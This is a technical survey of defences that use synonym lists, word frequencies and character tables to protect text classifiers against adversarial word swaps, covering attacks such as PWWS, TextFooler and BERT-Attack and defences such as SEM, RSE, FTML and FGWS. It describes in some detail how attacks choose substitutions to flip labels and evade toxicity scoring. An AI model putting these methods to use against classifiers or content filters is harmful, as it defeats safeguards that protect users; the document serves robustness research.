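# Using synonym lists and other external knowledge bases to defend language models against adversarial text changes

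## What these defences protect against and what they look up

An attacker can make a language model give a wrong answer by swapping a word for a synonym, dropping a letter, or replacing a Latin character with a Cyrillic one. A human reader notices little and still understands the text the same way. One family of defences relies on a lexical resource, which is a list or database of words, characters or their relations that people made independently of the model. Much of the published work dates from 2018 to 2022 and protects text classifiers, which sort texts into a few categories, such as positive and negative reviews.

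In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) tested a neural network trained on reviews from the film site IMDB. One review began "This movie had terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors", and the network labelled it negative with 78.0% confidence. They then replaced five words. "Terrible" became "horrific" for the acting and the plot and "horrifying" for the choice of actors, "considered" became "regarded", and "kids" became "youngsters". The network labelled the changed review positive with 59.8% confidence, although a human reader would still see it as negative.

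### When an altered text counts as adversarial

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err while a human would still give the original answer. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, write this down with three ingredients: the classifier f, an imaginary oracle c that always gives the correct label, and a measure d of the distance between two texts. A text x′ is an adversarial example if the data contain some text x such that

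d(x, x′) < ε  and  f(x′) ≠ c(x′) = c(x) = f(x).

Read from right to left, the chain means that the classifier labels the original text correctly, the change leaves the correct label the same, and the classifier labels the altered text wrongly. ε limits how far the altered text may be from the original.

The difficulty is computing c, since a program that could do so would replace the classifier. Attackers therefore enforce the distance condition and then ask people whether the original label still applies. Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 altered reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original label. The volunteers also rated how similar each altered review was to its original, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. The paper calls this a small difference, though it is close to the middle of the scale.

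*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) offers a statistical explanation for why "horrific" would push a classifier towards "positive". A language has a very large vocabulary and a training set is finite, so many words appear more often under one label by chance. A rare synonym of a negative word may have appeared mostly in positive reviews, and the classifier then treats it as evidence that a review is positive. On this account, a synonym list might well help, because it holds a fact missing from the training set, that "horrific" is close to "terrible".

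### Synonyms, misspellings and lookalikes

The defences deal with three kinds of change. One is synonym substitution, in which an attacker swaps words for near-synonyms, either listed or computed, until the model's output changes. Every word in the result is spelled correctly, so this kind is the hardest to detect automatically.

Misspelling attacks change individual characters. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018) showed in *HotFlip* that a few character swaps can greatly lower the accuracy of a classifier that processes text letter by letter. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) report in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* that extra full stops and spaces inside words lowered the toxicity scores from Google's Perspective, a service that rates abusive comments. They also note that a spell-checker easily detects character-level attacks.

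Attackers can swap in lookalike characters or insert invisible ones, so that a reader sees the same word but the model receives a different string that may never have appeared in its training data. For example, Latin a and Cyrillic а look the same but have different character codes, and a zero-width space takes up no room on the screen.

Attackers can also paraphrase whole sentences or append distracting ones. A list of words or characters has little to offer against that.

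### How a synonym attack chooses its words

The typical attacker has "black-box" access: it can submit texts to the model and see the confidence scores, but knows nothing about the model's internals. It chooses which position to change and which word to put there. *TextAttack* (2020), a software toolkit that reimplements many published attacks, splits each attack into a search method, a transformation that proposes replacements, and constraints that reject some of them. The five attacks below differ in all three. The source of the replacements matters most for a defence built on a word list.

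*Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018) describes the simplest of these attacks, a greedy search. At each step, the search tries every permitted one-word change anywhere in the text and keeps the one that most raises the score of the wrong label. It stops when that score reaches 0.7 or when it has replaced half the words. The candidates for a word are its 15 nearest neighbours among counter-fitted word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that places a word in a space, and counter-fitting adjusts the vectors so that listed synonyms lie close together and listed antonyms far apart. Two limits serve as the distance d. The average of the text's word vectors may not move far, and for reviews and news the log-probability that a simple language model assigns to the text may not change by more than 2 nats, a factor of about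 seven in probability. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network of the time, labelled 95.3% of unaltered Yelp reviews correctly. Its accuracy was 94.5% after random swaps and 24.0% after the swaps chosen by the search.

Greedy search can get stuck when no single further swap helps. The genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues instead keeps 60 altered versions of the text at once. To make a new version, it picks two parents, favouring those with higher scores for the wrong label, and takes each word at random from one parent or the other. It then mutates one word by collecting up to eight counter-fitted neighbours within a fixed distance, keeping the four that a language model finds most plausible in that spot, and inserting the one that most raises the wrong label's score. It stops after 20 generations and may change at most a fifth of the words in a film review. The attack succeeded on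 97% of reviews, compared with 52% for greedy use of the mutation step alone.

PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, takes its candidates from WordNet, a hand-built English database that groups words into synonym sets, one set for each sense. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, first find for each word wᵢ the synonym that most lowers the probability of the true label, and call that drop ΔPᵢ. They also measure the word's saliency Sᵢ, the drop in the same probability when an "unknown word" marker takes its place. The score

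Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ

fixes the order of replacement, where the softmax function turns the saliencies into positive weights that sum to one. A word goes early if the classifier leans on it and WordNet holds a damaging synonym for it. The attack cut the accuracy of an LSTM on IMDB from 84.86% to 2.00% while replacing 3.38% of the words. In one review a single swap was enough: "funny" became "laughable", and a positive label at 96.72% confidence turned into a negative one at 74.78%. That swap is a little unfair, since "laughable" can be an insult, but the review still ends by recommending the film. PWWS also exchanges names of people, places and organisations for other names of the same type, and those are not synonyms in any sense.

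*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that ranks words by deleting each in turn and measuring the change in the model's score. It returns to counter-fitted vectors for candidate replacements, up to 50 per word, and filters them more strictly. A replacement must have the same part of speech, and the new text must be similar enough to the old one when both are compared using a sentence encoder (a network that turns a sentence into a vector). If any candidates flip the label, TextFooler picks the one most similar in meaning. Otherwise, it picks the one that lowers the model's confidence most and moves to the next word. The main target was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers then fine-tuned for particular tasks. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. When the attack picked positions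 at random and changed the same share of words, BERT still scored 68.3%. The filters let some nonsense through, such as replacing "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man who shows ransom money to another.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) finds replacement words with an ordinary BERT instead of a synonym list. It ranks words by blanking them out, then feeds BERT the complete sentence and takes its top predictions at each position as candidates. The word stays visible in this second step because, if "cat" were blanked out of "I like the cat", "dog" would be an equally fluent guess. BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack still uses a synonym dictionary to remove antonyms. But the candidates depend on the surrounding sentence, so a defender cannot list them word by word in advance.

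The same paper compares three of the attacks on an IMDB-fine-tuned BERT model, which had scored 90.9% before any attack. The figure for the genetic algorithm comes from only 50 reviews.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |

These scores are from 2020, and newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, but this line of work continues. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) combines a genetic search with BERT-Attack-style replacements and uses word vectors to keep the meaning close to the original. It lowers the accuracy of several pre-trained models further than earlier attacks did.

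### WordNet, counter-fitted vectors and the other resources

WordNet's basic unit is the sense. In *WordNet*, Miller (1995) gives the example of the noun "leaf", which has three synonym sets: one with "leafage" and "foliage" for the part of a plant, one with "folio" for a sheet of paper, and one for the hinged flap of a table. Pointers connect the sets, so a program can look up opposites, broader terms (a maple is a tree) and parts (a hat has a brim). The 1995 edition held more than 118,000 word forms and 90,000 senses. It covered nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, but not prepositions, pronouns or determiners.

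WordNet does not determine which sense of a word a writer had in mind, and Miller called this an "unmet requirement". It matters for both attacks and defences. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example "I highly recommend it". WordNet lists "commend" under the sense of "recommend" that fits, and "urge" and "advocate" under another sense, as in recommending that people not travel. PWWS pools the synonyms for all senses, so "urge" also becomes a candidate. Chiang and Lee found that only about a fifth of PWWS's swaps matched the sense of the original word. A hand-built database also falls behind as the language changes. Open English Wordnet, a continuation of the project, lists the tablet computer among the new or improved entries in its December 2022 release.

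Counter-fitted vectors are a computed list made partly from hand-made ones. Ordinary word vectors come from counting which words occur near which, and opposites occur in much the same company. In GloVe, a widely used set of such vectors, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, move the vectors so as to minimise a cost with three equally weighted terms:

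- a penalty for every listed antonym pair that lies closer than a distance of 1, the distance at which two vectors stand at right angles;
- a penalty for any distance at all between listed synonyms;
- a penalty wherever words that were neighbours in the original space have drifted apart.

The 12,802 antonym pairs come from WordNet and PPDB, a large database of paraphrases. The 31,828 synonym pairs come from PPDB alone. After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

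The last of those is not a synonym. The vocabulary has 76,427 words, so there are about two synonym pairs for every five words, and for many words co-occurrence in text still determines the nearest neighbours. Each spelling also has only one vector, however many senses it has. In the version that the 2018 greedy search used, the nearest neighbours of "bad" include "inclement", "naughty" and "rotten", which suit weather, children and fruit. In papers on attacks or defences, a word's synonym set is often every word within some radius of it in this space, up to a maximum number, so the set changes with the radius.

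The remaining resources are simpler. A spelling dictionary lists accepted word forms, and a program can compare an unknown string with them by edit distance, the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. Word-frequency counts record how often each word occurs in a general corpus or in the model's own training data. They don't include meanings, but they do show that "terrible" is common and "horrific" is not. Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, comes with published tables of character properties. One lists confusable characters, which have different codes but look the same or nearly so, and others define normal forms that merge different encodings of one character.

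### Four ways to use a resource

A defence can normalise the input by rewriting different forms to one standard form before the model reads it. If "terrible", "horrific" and "horrifying" all turn into one code, three of the attack's five changes to the film review disappear. Wang and colleagues do this with groups of counter-fitted neighbours, and spelling correctors and character tables work the same way. But the model also loses every distinction the rewriting removes, including ones an honest writer intended.

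A defence can also check the text without changing it, by looking for strings outside the dictionary, letters from mixed alphabets or an unusual number of rare words. Suspicious text can then go to a person or through a correction step. Surnames, slang and technical terms can trigger the same checks, so the false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate.

Another approach gives the model the word relations in WordNet, either as an extra input or by using them to shape its internal calculations. This can help the model treat "horrific" as similar in meaning to "terrible", but does not guarantee that it will.

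Finally, a resource can define the set of changes used to train a model or prove something about it. If each word w in a text has a synonym set S(w), the attacker can produce any text that has one member of S(w) at each position. Twenty replaceable words with eight alternatives each give 9²⁰ versions, about 12 billion billion. Training on a sample of these versions gives limited protection. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversarial reviews to their training data and found no gain in robustness on new ones. In a similar experiment with TextFooler, Jin and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews from 11.5% to 18.7%. This is why some researchers looked instead for mathematical bounds that cover the whole set. Such a proof assumes that every listed swap keeps the correct label, and it does not cover swaps missing from the list.

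### Clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, certified accuracy

Three measures recur in tests of these systems. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs the model gets right. Accuracy under attack is the share it still gets right after a given attack has tried to change its answer. Certified accuracy is the share for which a proof shows that the model's answer stays correct under every change in a stated set.

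If a model labels nine out of ten film reviews correctly, its clean accuracy is 90%. An attack that replaces words using a fixed synonym table then flips four of those nine labels, which leaves five correct and an accuracy under attack of 50%. For three of the ten reviews, a proof method shows that no combination of swaps from the table can change the model's correct label, so certified accuracy is 30%.

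The two reviews that make up the gap between 50% accuracy under attack and 30% certified accuracy survived this attack but were not proven safe. A better search through the same table might flip them, or they may be safe and the proof method too crude to show it. Accuracy under attack is therefore an optimistic estimate, which a better attacker can lower, and certified accuracy is a pessimistic one. No attacker who keeps to the table can push this model below 30%, but one who uses a different table can.

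Accuracy under attack also depends on the rules the attacker has to follow. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared defences under common conditions. It allowed at most 50 synonyms per word, set a minimum similarity between the altered text and the original, and capped the number of queries and the share of words changed (30% for news items, 10% for the much longer IMDB reviews). Under those limits, TextFooler reduced an undefended BERT's accuracy on a news-sorting task to 19.1%. TextFooler's own paper reported 12.5%, for a different fine-tuned copy of BERT. A difference of a few points between defences tested in different papers may come from the attack rules rather than the defences.

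How well a defence works also depends on what the attacker knows. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence in place. Against a normaliser, for instance, it would search only for swaps that the synonym groups fail to merge. A score against standard TextFooler does not measure how the defence would fare against an adaptive attack.

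## Synonym Encoding Method: one code for each group of synonyms

The Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) normalises a text by giving each group of synonyms a single code. Wang, Jin and He introduced it in *Natural Language Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Word Level* (2019). The 2021 version, *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, has a fourth author and adds tests on BERT.

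One of the paper's examples is a film review that praises "a unique masterpiece". A classifier labelled it positive with 99.7% confidence, but negative with 86.2% confidence after an attack changed "unique" to "sole". If both words had the same code, the classifier would receive the same input for both versions of the review.

Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness to poor generalisation. Almost any training text has close variants that the model has never seen and gets wrong. Labelling all those variants would take far too much work, so SEM maps them to one text. The defended classifier computes f(E(x)), where the encoder E replaces each word of the text x with its code. If x′ differs from x only in words that share a code, then E(x′) = E(x) and the output can't change. This is guaranteed for any number of swaps and takes one table lookup per word. Deciding which words should share a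 code is the hard part.

### Why merging every listed pair fails

The obvious rule, giving two words the same code whenever the list pairs them, merges whole chains of synonyms, however long. If "good" shares a code with "fine", and "fine" shares one with "okay", then "good" and "okay" share one too, whether or not the list pairs them. Words further apart in a chain are less similar in meaning, but they still get the same code.

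Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, tried this on a vocabulary of 50,000 words. They linked each word to up to eight of its nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted space, within a distance limit, and merged all words connected by a chain of links into one class. One class had 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Counter-fitting pushes listed antonyms apart, but a chain of short steps can still connect them. Another 24,389 words had no neighbours, and the remaining 6,500 or so, 13% of the vocabulary, were in smaller groups.

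A sentiment classifier is useless if "excellent" and "terrible" have the same code. The encoder therefore has to cut long chains of synonyms, and every cut separates two words listed as synonyms.

### How SEM assigns the codes

SEM builds its table once, before training. It starts from a synonym set for each word w, written Syn(w, δ, k), which contains at most k words, the nearest ones to w, all closer than δ:

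Syn(w, δ, k) = {ŵ₁, …, ŵₖ : ‖w − ŵ₁‖ ≤ … ≤ ‖w − ŵₖ‖ < δ}.

The distances are ordinary straight-line distances between counter-fitted GloVe vectors. Wang and colleagues set δ = 0.5 and k = 10. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Mark every word in the dictionary as having no code.
2. Sort the dictionary by frequency, with the most common word first.
3. Take the next word w. If it already has a code, skip it.
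4. If any word in Syn(w, δ, k) has a code, find the nearest such word and give its code to w.
5. If no word in the set has one, w becomes its own code and starts a new group.
6. Give w's code to every word in Syn(w, δ, k) that still lacks one.
7. Go back to step 3 until the dictionary runs out.

Each code is the word that started its group, so encoded text still consists of words. The classifier's architecture doesn't change. Its developer trains it on an encoded version of the original training set, and the encoder also processes each input when the model is in use.

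Two existing groups never merge, because step 3 skips every word that already has a code. This prevents the collapse that Jia and colleagues found. But a group can still grow along a chain, because step 4 lets a new word join through any neighbour, even one far from the word that started the group.

The groups depend on the order in which the algorithm visits the words. Suppose, as an invented example, that the list has only three synonym pairs: good and fine, fine and okay, and okay and mediocre. The algorithm visits the words in the order good, fine, okay, mediocre. "Good" has no neighbour with a code, so it starts a group, and "fine" gets the same code. The algorithm then skips "fine" because it already has a code. "Okay" has no code, but its neighbour "fine" does, so "okay" and "mediocre" both get that code. All four words now have the code "good", so the model receives "a mediocre film"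 as "a good film".

Suppose the algorithm instead visits the words in the order good, mediocre, fine, okay. "Good" again starts a group, which also includes "fine". The only neighbour of "mediocre" is "okay", which has no code yet, so "mediocre" starts a second group, which also includes "okay". The algorithm then skips "fine" and "okay" because they already have codes.

| Word | Code after visiting good, fine, okay, mediocre | Code after visiting good, mediocre, fine, okay |
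|---|---|---|
| good | good | good |
| fine | good | good |
| okay | good | mediocre |
| mediocre | good | mediocre |

The table with two codes keeps "good" and "mediocre" apart, but it also separates "fine" from "okay", which the list gives as synonyms. If an attacker changes "fine" to "okay", the model sees "good" change to "mediocre", which is a bigger change in meaning than the original swap. SEM can therefore merge words that differ too much in meaning and separate words that are synonyms, and a large vocabulary is likely to have both faults in different places.

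The cap of k neighbours can open further gaps because it makes the lists one-sided. A word in a crowded part of the space may have more than ten words within the radius, so its list will leave some of them out. Some of the omitted words will still list that word, but they may join another group before the algorithm connects them to it.

### Tests on reviews, news and questions

Wang and colleagues used three datasets: IMDB film reviews, AG's News (news items in four topics) and Yahoo! Answers (questions and answers in ten topics). They trained four models on each dataset: a CNN, which detects short phrases that help classify the text; an LSTM; a Bi-LSTM, which reads the text in both directions; and BERT. They then sampled 200 correctly classified texts from each dataset and attacked them with the greedy search, the genetic algorithm and PWWS. The attacks could query the defended model with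 its encoder in place, so they could use its scores to find swaps that still changed the output.

The results for IMDB under PWWS, as published in 2021, were:

| Model | Clean accuracy, normal training | Clean accuracy, SEM | Accuracy under attack, normal training | Accuracy under attack, SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88.7% | 86.8% | 4.4% | 71.1% |
| LSTM | 87.3% | 86.8% | 2.2% | 77.3% |
| Bi-LSTM | 88.2% | 87.6% | 1.8% | 76.1% |
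| BERT | 92.3% | 89.5% | 40.7% | 89.3% |

BERT's accuracy under attack rose by almost 49 points, while its clean accuracy fell by 2.8 points. BERT's accuracy under the greedy search and the genetic algorithm was also 89.3%. The three searches probably ended at the same score because hardly any of the swaps available to them changed the encoded text. On Yahoo! Answers, SEM raised BERT's accuracy under PWWS from 34.3% to 66.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 77.7% to 76.2%.

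Adversarial training, with PWWS examples equal to a tenth of the training set, helped much less than SEM. It raised the IMDB CNN from 4.4% to 5.3% and BERT from 40.7% to 52.2%. Interval bound training, which trains a model to meet a mathematical guarantee, matched or beat SEM on most of the CNN tests but lowered clean accuracy more (to 78.6% on IMDB). With only 200 texts, sampling error is about six points either way at a score of 75%, which could account for small differences between defences but not for the jump from 2.2% to 77.3%.

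Attackers who can't query a model may write texts that fool a different model and hope they also fool the target. On AG's News, PWWS texts made to fool an undefended CNN lowered an undefended LSTM's accuracy to 70.5%, but an LSTM with SEM scored 90.5%. BERT scored 90.5% on the same texts with or without SEM, so it needed little protection from them.

SEM also trains quickly. In *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Wang and He (2022) timed several defences on BERT with Yahoo! Answers. One pass through the training data took 371 minutes with SEM, the same as normal training, and 2,523 minutes with a form of adversarial training.

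### Defence and attacks drew on the same vectors

The attackers in these tests were unusually restricted. PWWS originally took its candidates from WordNet, but Wang and colleagues made every attack choose from the counter-fitted space that SEM also uses. The attackers could therefore substitute only the kind of synonyms that SEM is designed to merge. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) object to a similar assumption in defences that come with proofs, because real adversaries can pick any synonyms they like.

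Even within the shared space, the attackers had fewer words to choose from than the defender. Yang and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the 2021 SEM paper, report that the attacks in that paper used the four nearest synonyms of each word, while the encoder used ten. They ran the test again with eight synonyms per word and 1,000 texts. With SEM, accuracy on IMDB under PWWS fell from 89.3% to 72.3% for BERT and from 71.1% to 62.2% for the CNN. Undefended BERT fell from 40.7% to 16.6%, so SEM still helped a great deal. But the claim that BERT loses almost no accuracy under attack depended on giving the attacker a short list of synonyms.

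On Yelp-5, where the model predicts a review's rating from one to five stars, the accuracy of BERT with SEM fell from 63.7% on unaltered reviews to 39.9% under the PWWS attack. Reviews with neighbouring ratings differ only slightly in how positive they are, so replacing one word with a synonym that SEM doesn't give the same code may be enough to change the prediction.

The 2019 paper also tested a genetic algorithm that can follow chains of synonyms. It may replace the word at one position several times, up to a fixed limit, and each time it looks up synonyms of the current word rather than the original. For example, "fine" could become "okay" and then "mediocre". On IMDB, the attack reduced the accuracy of undefended models to 0.9%. A CNN with SEM kept 65.1% and an LSTM with SEM kept 71.2%, each about six points lower than under PWWS. SEM holds up fairly well here, presumably because its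 own groups also grow along chains. However, the more replacements the attack makes at one position, the more likely the text's meaning is to change. The results tables in the 2021 version omit this attack.

### Visiting order, distance and number of neighbours

The frequency ordering in step 2 of the algorithm matters a lot. Wang and colleagues tested it on IMDB by visiting only the most common words in order of frequency, varying their number from 0 to 50,000, and visiting the rest in arbitrary order. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy under attack was poor when the whole order was arbitrary, though still better than with adversarial training, and it rose quickly as more words were ordered by frequency. Ordering the top 400 words was enough for BERT, and the top 5,000 for the other models.

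The four-word example suggests why it helps to visit common words first. An arbitrary order can start groups at rare words and give two common synonyms different codes, and an attacker will find common words in almost every text. Frequency order groups each common word with its neighbours before the method reaches the rare words. It doesn't protect against over-merging. If "good" is the most common word in the example and "mediocre" the rarest, frequency order gives all four words the same code.

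To choose δ, the team varied it from 0 to 1.2 with k fixed at 10. At δ = 0, no word has any synonyms and the encoder does nothing. Accuracy under attack rose steeply from there, peaked at 0.5, and then declined as unrelated words began to share codes. BERT was an exception. Under the greedy and genetic attacks, its accuracy was lowest at δ = 0.1, lower even than with no encoder. This may be partly because a table of many tiny groups has many borders where a swap like "fine" to "okay" can be magnified.

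They then varied k, the number of neighbours, from 5 to 15 with δ fixed at 0.5. With five neighbours, some close synonyms still had different codes. Ten gave the best results, and more than ten gave slightly worse ones. Changing k had almost no effect on BERT. Clean accuracy fell slightly as k or δ increased.

The values δ = 0.5 and k = 10 therefore worked best on IMDB against these attacks, so the IMDB scores probably overstate the method's effectiveness a little. The other two datasets are a fairer check, and SEM gave large gains on those as well.

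### Whether the lost distinctions matter

To test whether the distinctions lost in merging synonyms matter, Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in AG's News test items with arbitrary dictionary words. The accuracy of a normally trained CNN fell by only 2.4%, and they conclude that text classifiers are robust to such replacements.

This is good evidence about random noise in news classification but weak evidence about merging synonyms. A sports report contains many words that indicate its topic, so a model can still classify it when a few words are replaced. Random replacement also usually misses the most informative words. The encoder, by contrast, merges the same words in every text, during both training and use, so the model cannot learn how they differ.

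The clean accuracy figures are a better argument for SEM. Reviews depend on shades of praise, yet SEM lowered accuracy on IMDB by 0.5 to 2.8 points. Yang and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy fell only two points, from 65.7% to 63.7%, even on the five-star Yelp task, where one would expect lost shades of meaning to matter. Reviewers tend to make their opinion clear more than once, which seems to make up for most of what the encoder removes.

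Giving synonyms the same code can remove information the model needs in tasks where one word decides the answer. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and must determine whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the invented pair "The soup is warm" and "The soup is hot", the first sentence does not entail the second. But if "warm" and "hot" share a code, the model receives two identical sentences, and the only sensible answer is entailment. Further training cannot fix this error, because the encoder has removed the difference between the two words.

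There is some evidence that a few words matter a lot in inference. When Jia and colleagues let the genetic attack change words only in the second sentence, which is usually short, a simple undefended model's accuracy fell from 83% to 40.5%. Some of those swaps may have changed the correct answer, which would be a further reason not to merge such words. Wang and colleagues suggest that SEM could serve other language tasks, but they tested it only on sentiment and topic classification, so their 2.4% figure doesn't carry over to inference.

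SEM also depends on the quality of the neighbours it groups. Chiang and Lee list 30 counter-fitted candidates for the word "team", which include "squad" and "group" but also "machine", "appliance", "computer" and "chore". SEM's limits of ten words and a distance of 0.5 would shorten such a list, but SEM measures that distance with the same kind of vectors. An encoder that merged "team" with "computer" would blur the distinction between sport and technology, two of the four topics in AG's News.

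### Random synonyms instead of a fixed table

Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, keep the synonym sets but drop the fixed codes. They argue that SEM still trains the model on only one version of each text, so an altered text whose encoding differs from that version may be unlike anything the model has seen. Their method, RSE, draws a substitution rate between a minimum and a maximum, picks words at random to match that rate, and replaces each with a random synonym. It repeats this in every pass through the training data, so the model sees different versions of each text with the same label. RSE also makes these random substitutions when the model is in use.

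On IMDB, RSE raised an LSTM's accuracy under PWWS from 26.3% to 82.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.8% to 87.0%. Wang and Wang compare the 82.2% with 77.3% for SEM, but they copied SEM's number from the 2019 SEM paper because the code wasn't available. This five-point lead is no evidence that RSE is better, because the two attacks were clearly not equally strong. An undefended LSTM scored 26.3% under PWWS in their experiment and only 2.2% in the SEM experiment. Wang and Wang also call SEM's loss of 21.1 points for the CNN on AG's News unacceptable, but the 2021 SEM paper reports a new result for that case, a drop of about nine points from 89.7% before the attack to 80.5% after.

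RSE's randomness also makes the evaluation harder to interpret. PWWS ranks words by small changes in the model's score, but with RSE the score changes between queries even if the text stays the same. Some of the measured robustness may come from disrupting the attack's search rather than from a better classifier. An adaptive attacker could submit each text many times and average the scores, but none of the three attacks in the paper does this.

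### Moving synonyms closer instead of merging them

Yang and colleagues start from a fault that no visiting order can repair. "Substantial" has more than one meaning and belongs to two synonym sets. SEM has to put it in one of them, and from then on the model sees no relation at all between "substantial" and the words in the other. Their alternative, Fast Triplet Metric Learning (FTML), leaves the text alone and adjusts the word vectors inside the model. For each word w it adds this penalty to the normal training loss:

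L(w) = average of d(w, w′) − average of min(d(w, w̃), α) + α.

Here d is the distance between two word vectors in the model, w′ ranges over the synonyms of w, and w̃ ranges over words drawn at random from the dictionary. The penalty shrinks as synonyms move closer and as random words move away, but moving a random word beyond the distance α does not reduce it further. The team set α to 0.7 times the average distance between words before training.

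Distances can express degrees of relatedness, which codes can't. After training, "substantial" lay 0.0004 from the words in one of its synonym sets on average, 3.85 from those in the other and 6.69 from an unrelated set. On IMDB, with attackers using eight synonyms per word, FTML came out ahead of SEM on all three models:

| Model | Clean accuracy, SEM | Clean accuracy, FTML | Accuracy under PWWS, SEM | Accuracy under PWWS, FTML |
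|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 87.6% | 88.1% | 62.2% | 81.1% |
| LSTM | 86.8% | 87.2% | 61.9% | 79.0% |
| BERT | 89.9% | 91.3% | 72.3% | 81.2% |

The chain problem returns in a milder form. When Yang and colleagues set α to 0, so that training pulled synonyms together without pushing other words apart, CNNs had their lowest clean accuracy on all three datasets. The researchers explain that words with several meanings then pull all their neighbours together, much as "fine" and "okay" connect "good" to "mediocre". Pushing random words apart counteracts this, but it does nothing for a pair that training never samples.

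FTML needs a vector for each whole word, but BERT splits less common words into pieces. FTML therefore adds whole words to BERT's vocabulary until it covers the 50,000 most frequent words in the dataset, which increases the vocabulary from 30,522 entries to 59,734. Accuracy under the PWWS attack was 81.2% with 50,000 words covered and 64.7% with 30,000. FTML also takes its synonyms from the same counter-fitted space as most of the attacks in its tests, so its scores have the same bias as SEM's.

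Researchers still use SEM as a baseline. Bouri and Saoud compare it with a training method that limits how strongly a model's output can react to changes in its input, and *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) extends that method. Both papers take their SEM scores from Yang and colleagues (2022), and neither includes FTML in its tables. For a Bi-LSTM under the PWWS attack, *S-GBT* reports accuracy of 86.1% on IMDB and 88.0% on Yahoo! Answers, against 61.9% and 57.0% for SEM. But Bouri and colleagues count only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, so a model with a clean accuracy of 66.4% on Yahoo! Answers can score 88.0% under attack. As a share of all texts, their results are about 76% on IMDB, well above SEM, and about 58% on Yahoo! Answers, roughly level with it.

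## Frequency-guided substitution: detecting attacks by their rare words

SEM rewrites every text, whether or not it has been attacked. A detector can instead rewrite a copy, compare the classifier's outputs on the two versions, and flag the text if they differ too much. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) introduces such a detector, called FGWS. It relies on the fact that synonym attacks usually replace a word with a rarer one, such as "terrible" with "horrific".

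### How much rarer the replacements are

Mozes and colleagues attacked RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, on 2,000 IMDb reviews and on SST-2, whose test set holds 1,821 sentences from film reviews. They counted how often each original word and each replacement occurred in the classifier's training data and took the natural logarithm of each count. The table shows the average logarithms and the effect size, Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the values. By convention, a d of 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

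| Data | Attack | Log frequency, original words | Log frequency, replacements | d | d without replacements unseen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Random synonyms | 7.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| IMDb | Genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| IMDb | PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| SST-2 | Genetic | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

A gap of 2.5 on this scale, as for PWWS on IMDb, means the replacement is typically about twelve times rarer than the original word. For the genetic attack, it is about sixteen times rarer.

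The gap is largest in the first row, where random words are replaced with random WordNet synonyms without consulting the classifier. So attackers don't seem to choose rare words deliberately. Most synonyms of a common word are less common than it is, so an attacker who uses a synonym list gets rare words whether or not they help.

On SST-2, much of the frequency gap comes from replacements that never occur in the training data. Without them, the effect is less than moderate, so a frequency-based detector would probably do worse on SST-2's short sentences.

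### How the detector works

Write φ(x) for the log frequency of word x in the classifier's training data. Given a text X that the classifier labels y, FGWS does the following:

1. Pick out every word with φ(x) below a threshold δ.
2. For each of these, collect its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours among GloVe word vectors (six neighbours for IMDb, eight for SST-2).
3. Replace the word with the most frequent candidate, provided that candidate is more frequent than the word itself. Call the result X′.
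4. Flag X as an attack if the classifier's confidence in y falls by more than a second threshold γ, that is, if f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ.

Mozes and colleagues set γ so that FGWS would flag at most 10% of unaltered validation texts. To choose δ, they altered the validation texts with a simple attack that replaces randomly chosen words with their most damaging WordNet synonyms, then kept the δ that best detected these attacks. FGWS therefore requires some sample attacks for tuning, but it doesn't require retraining the classifier.

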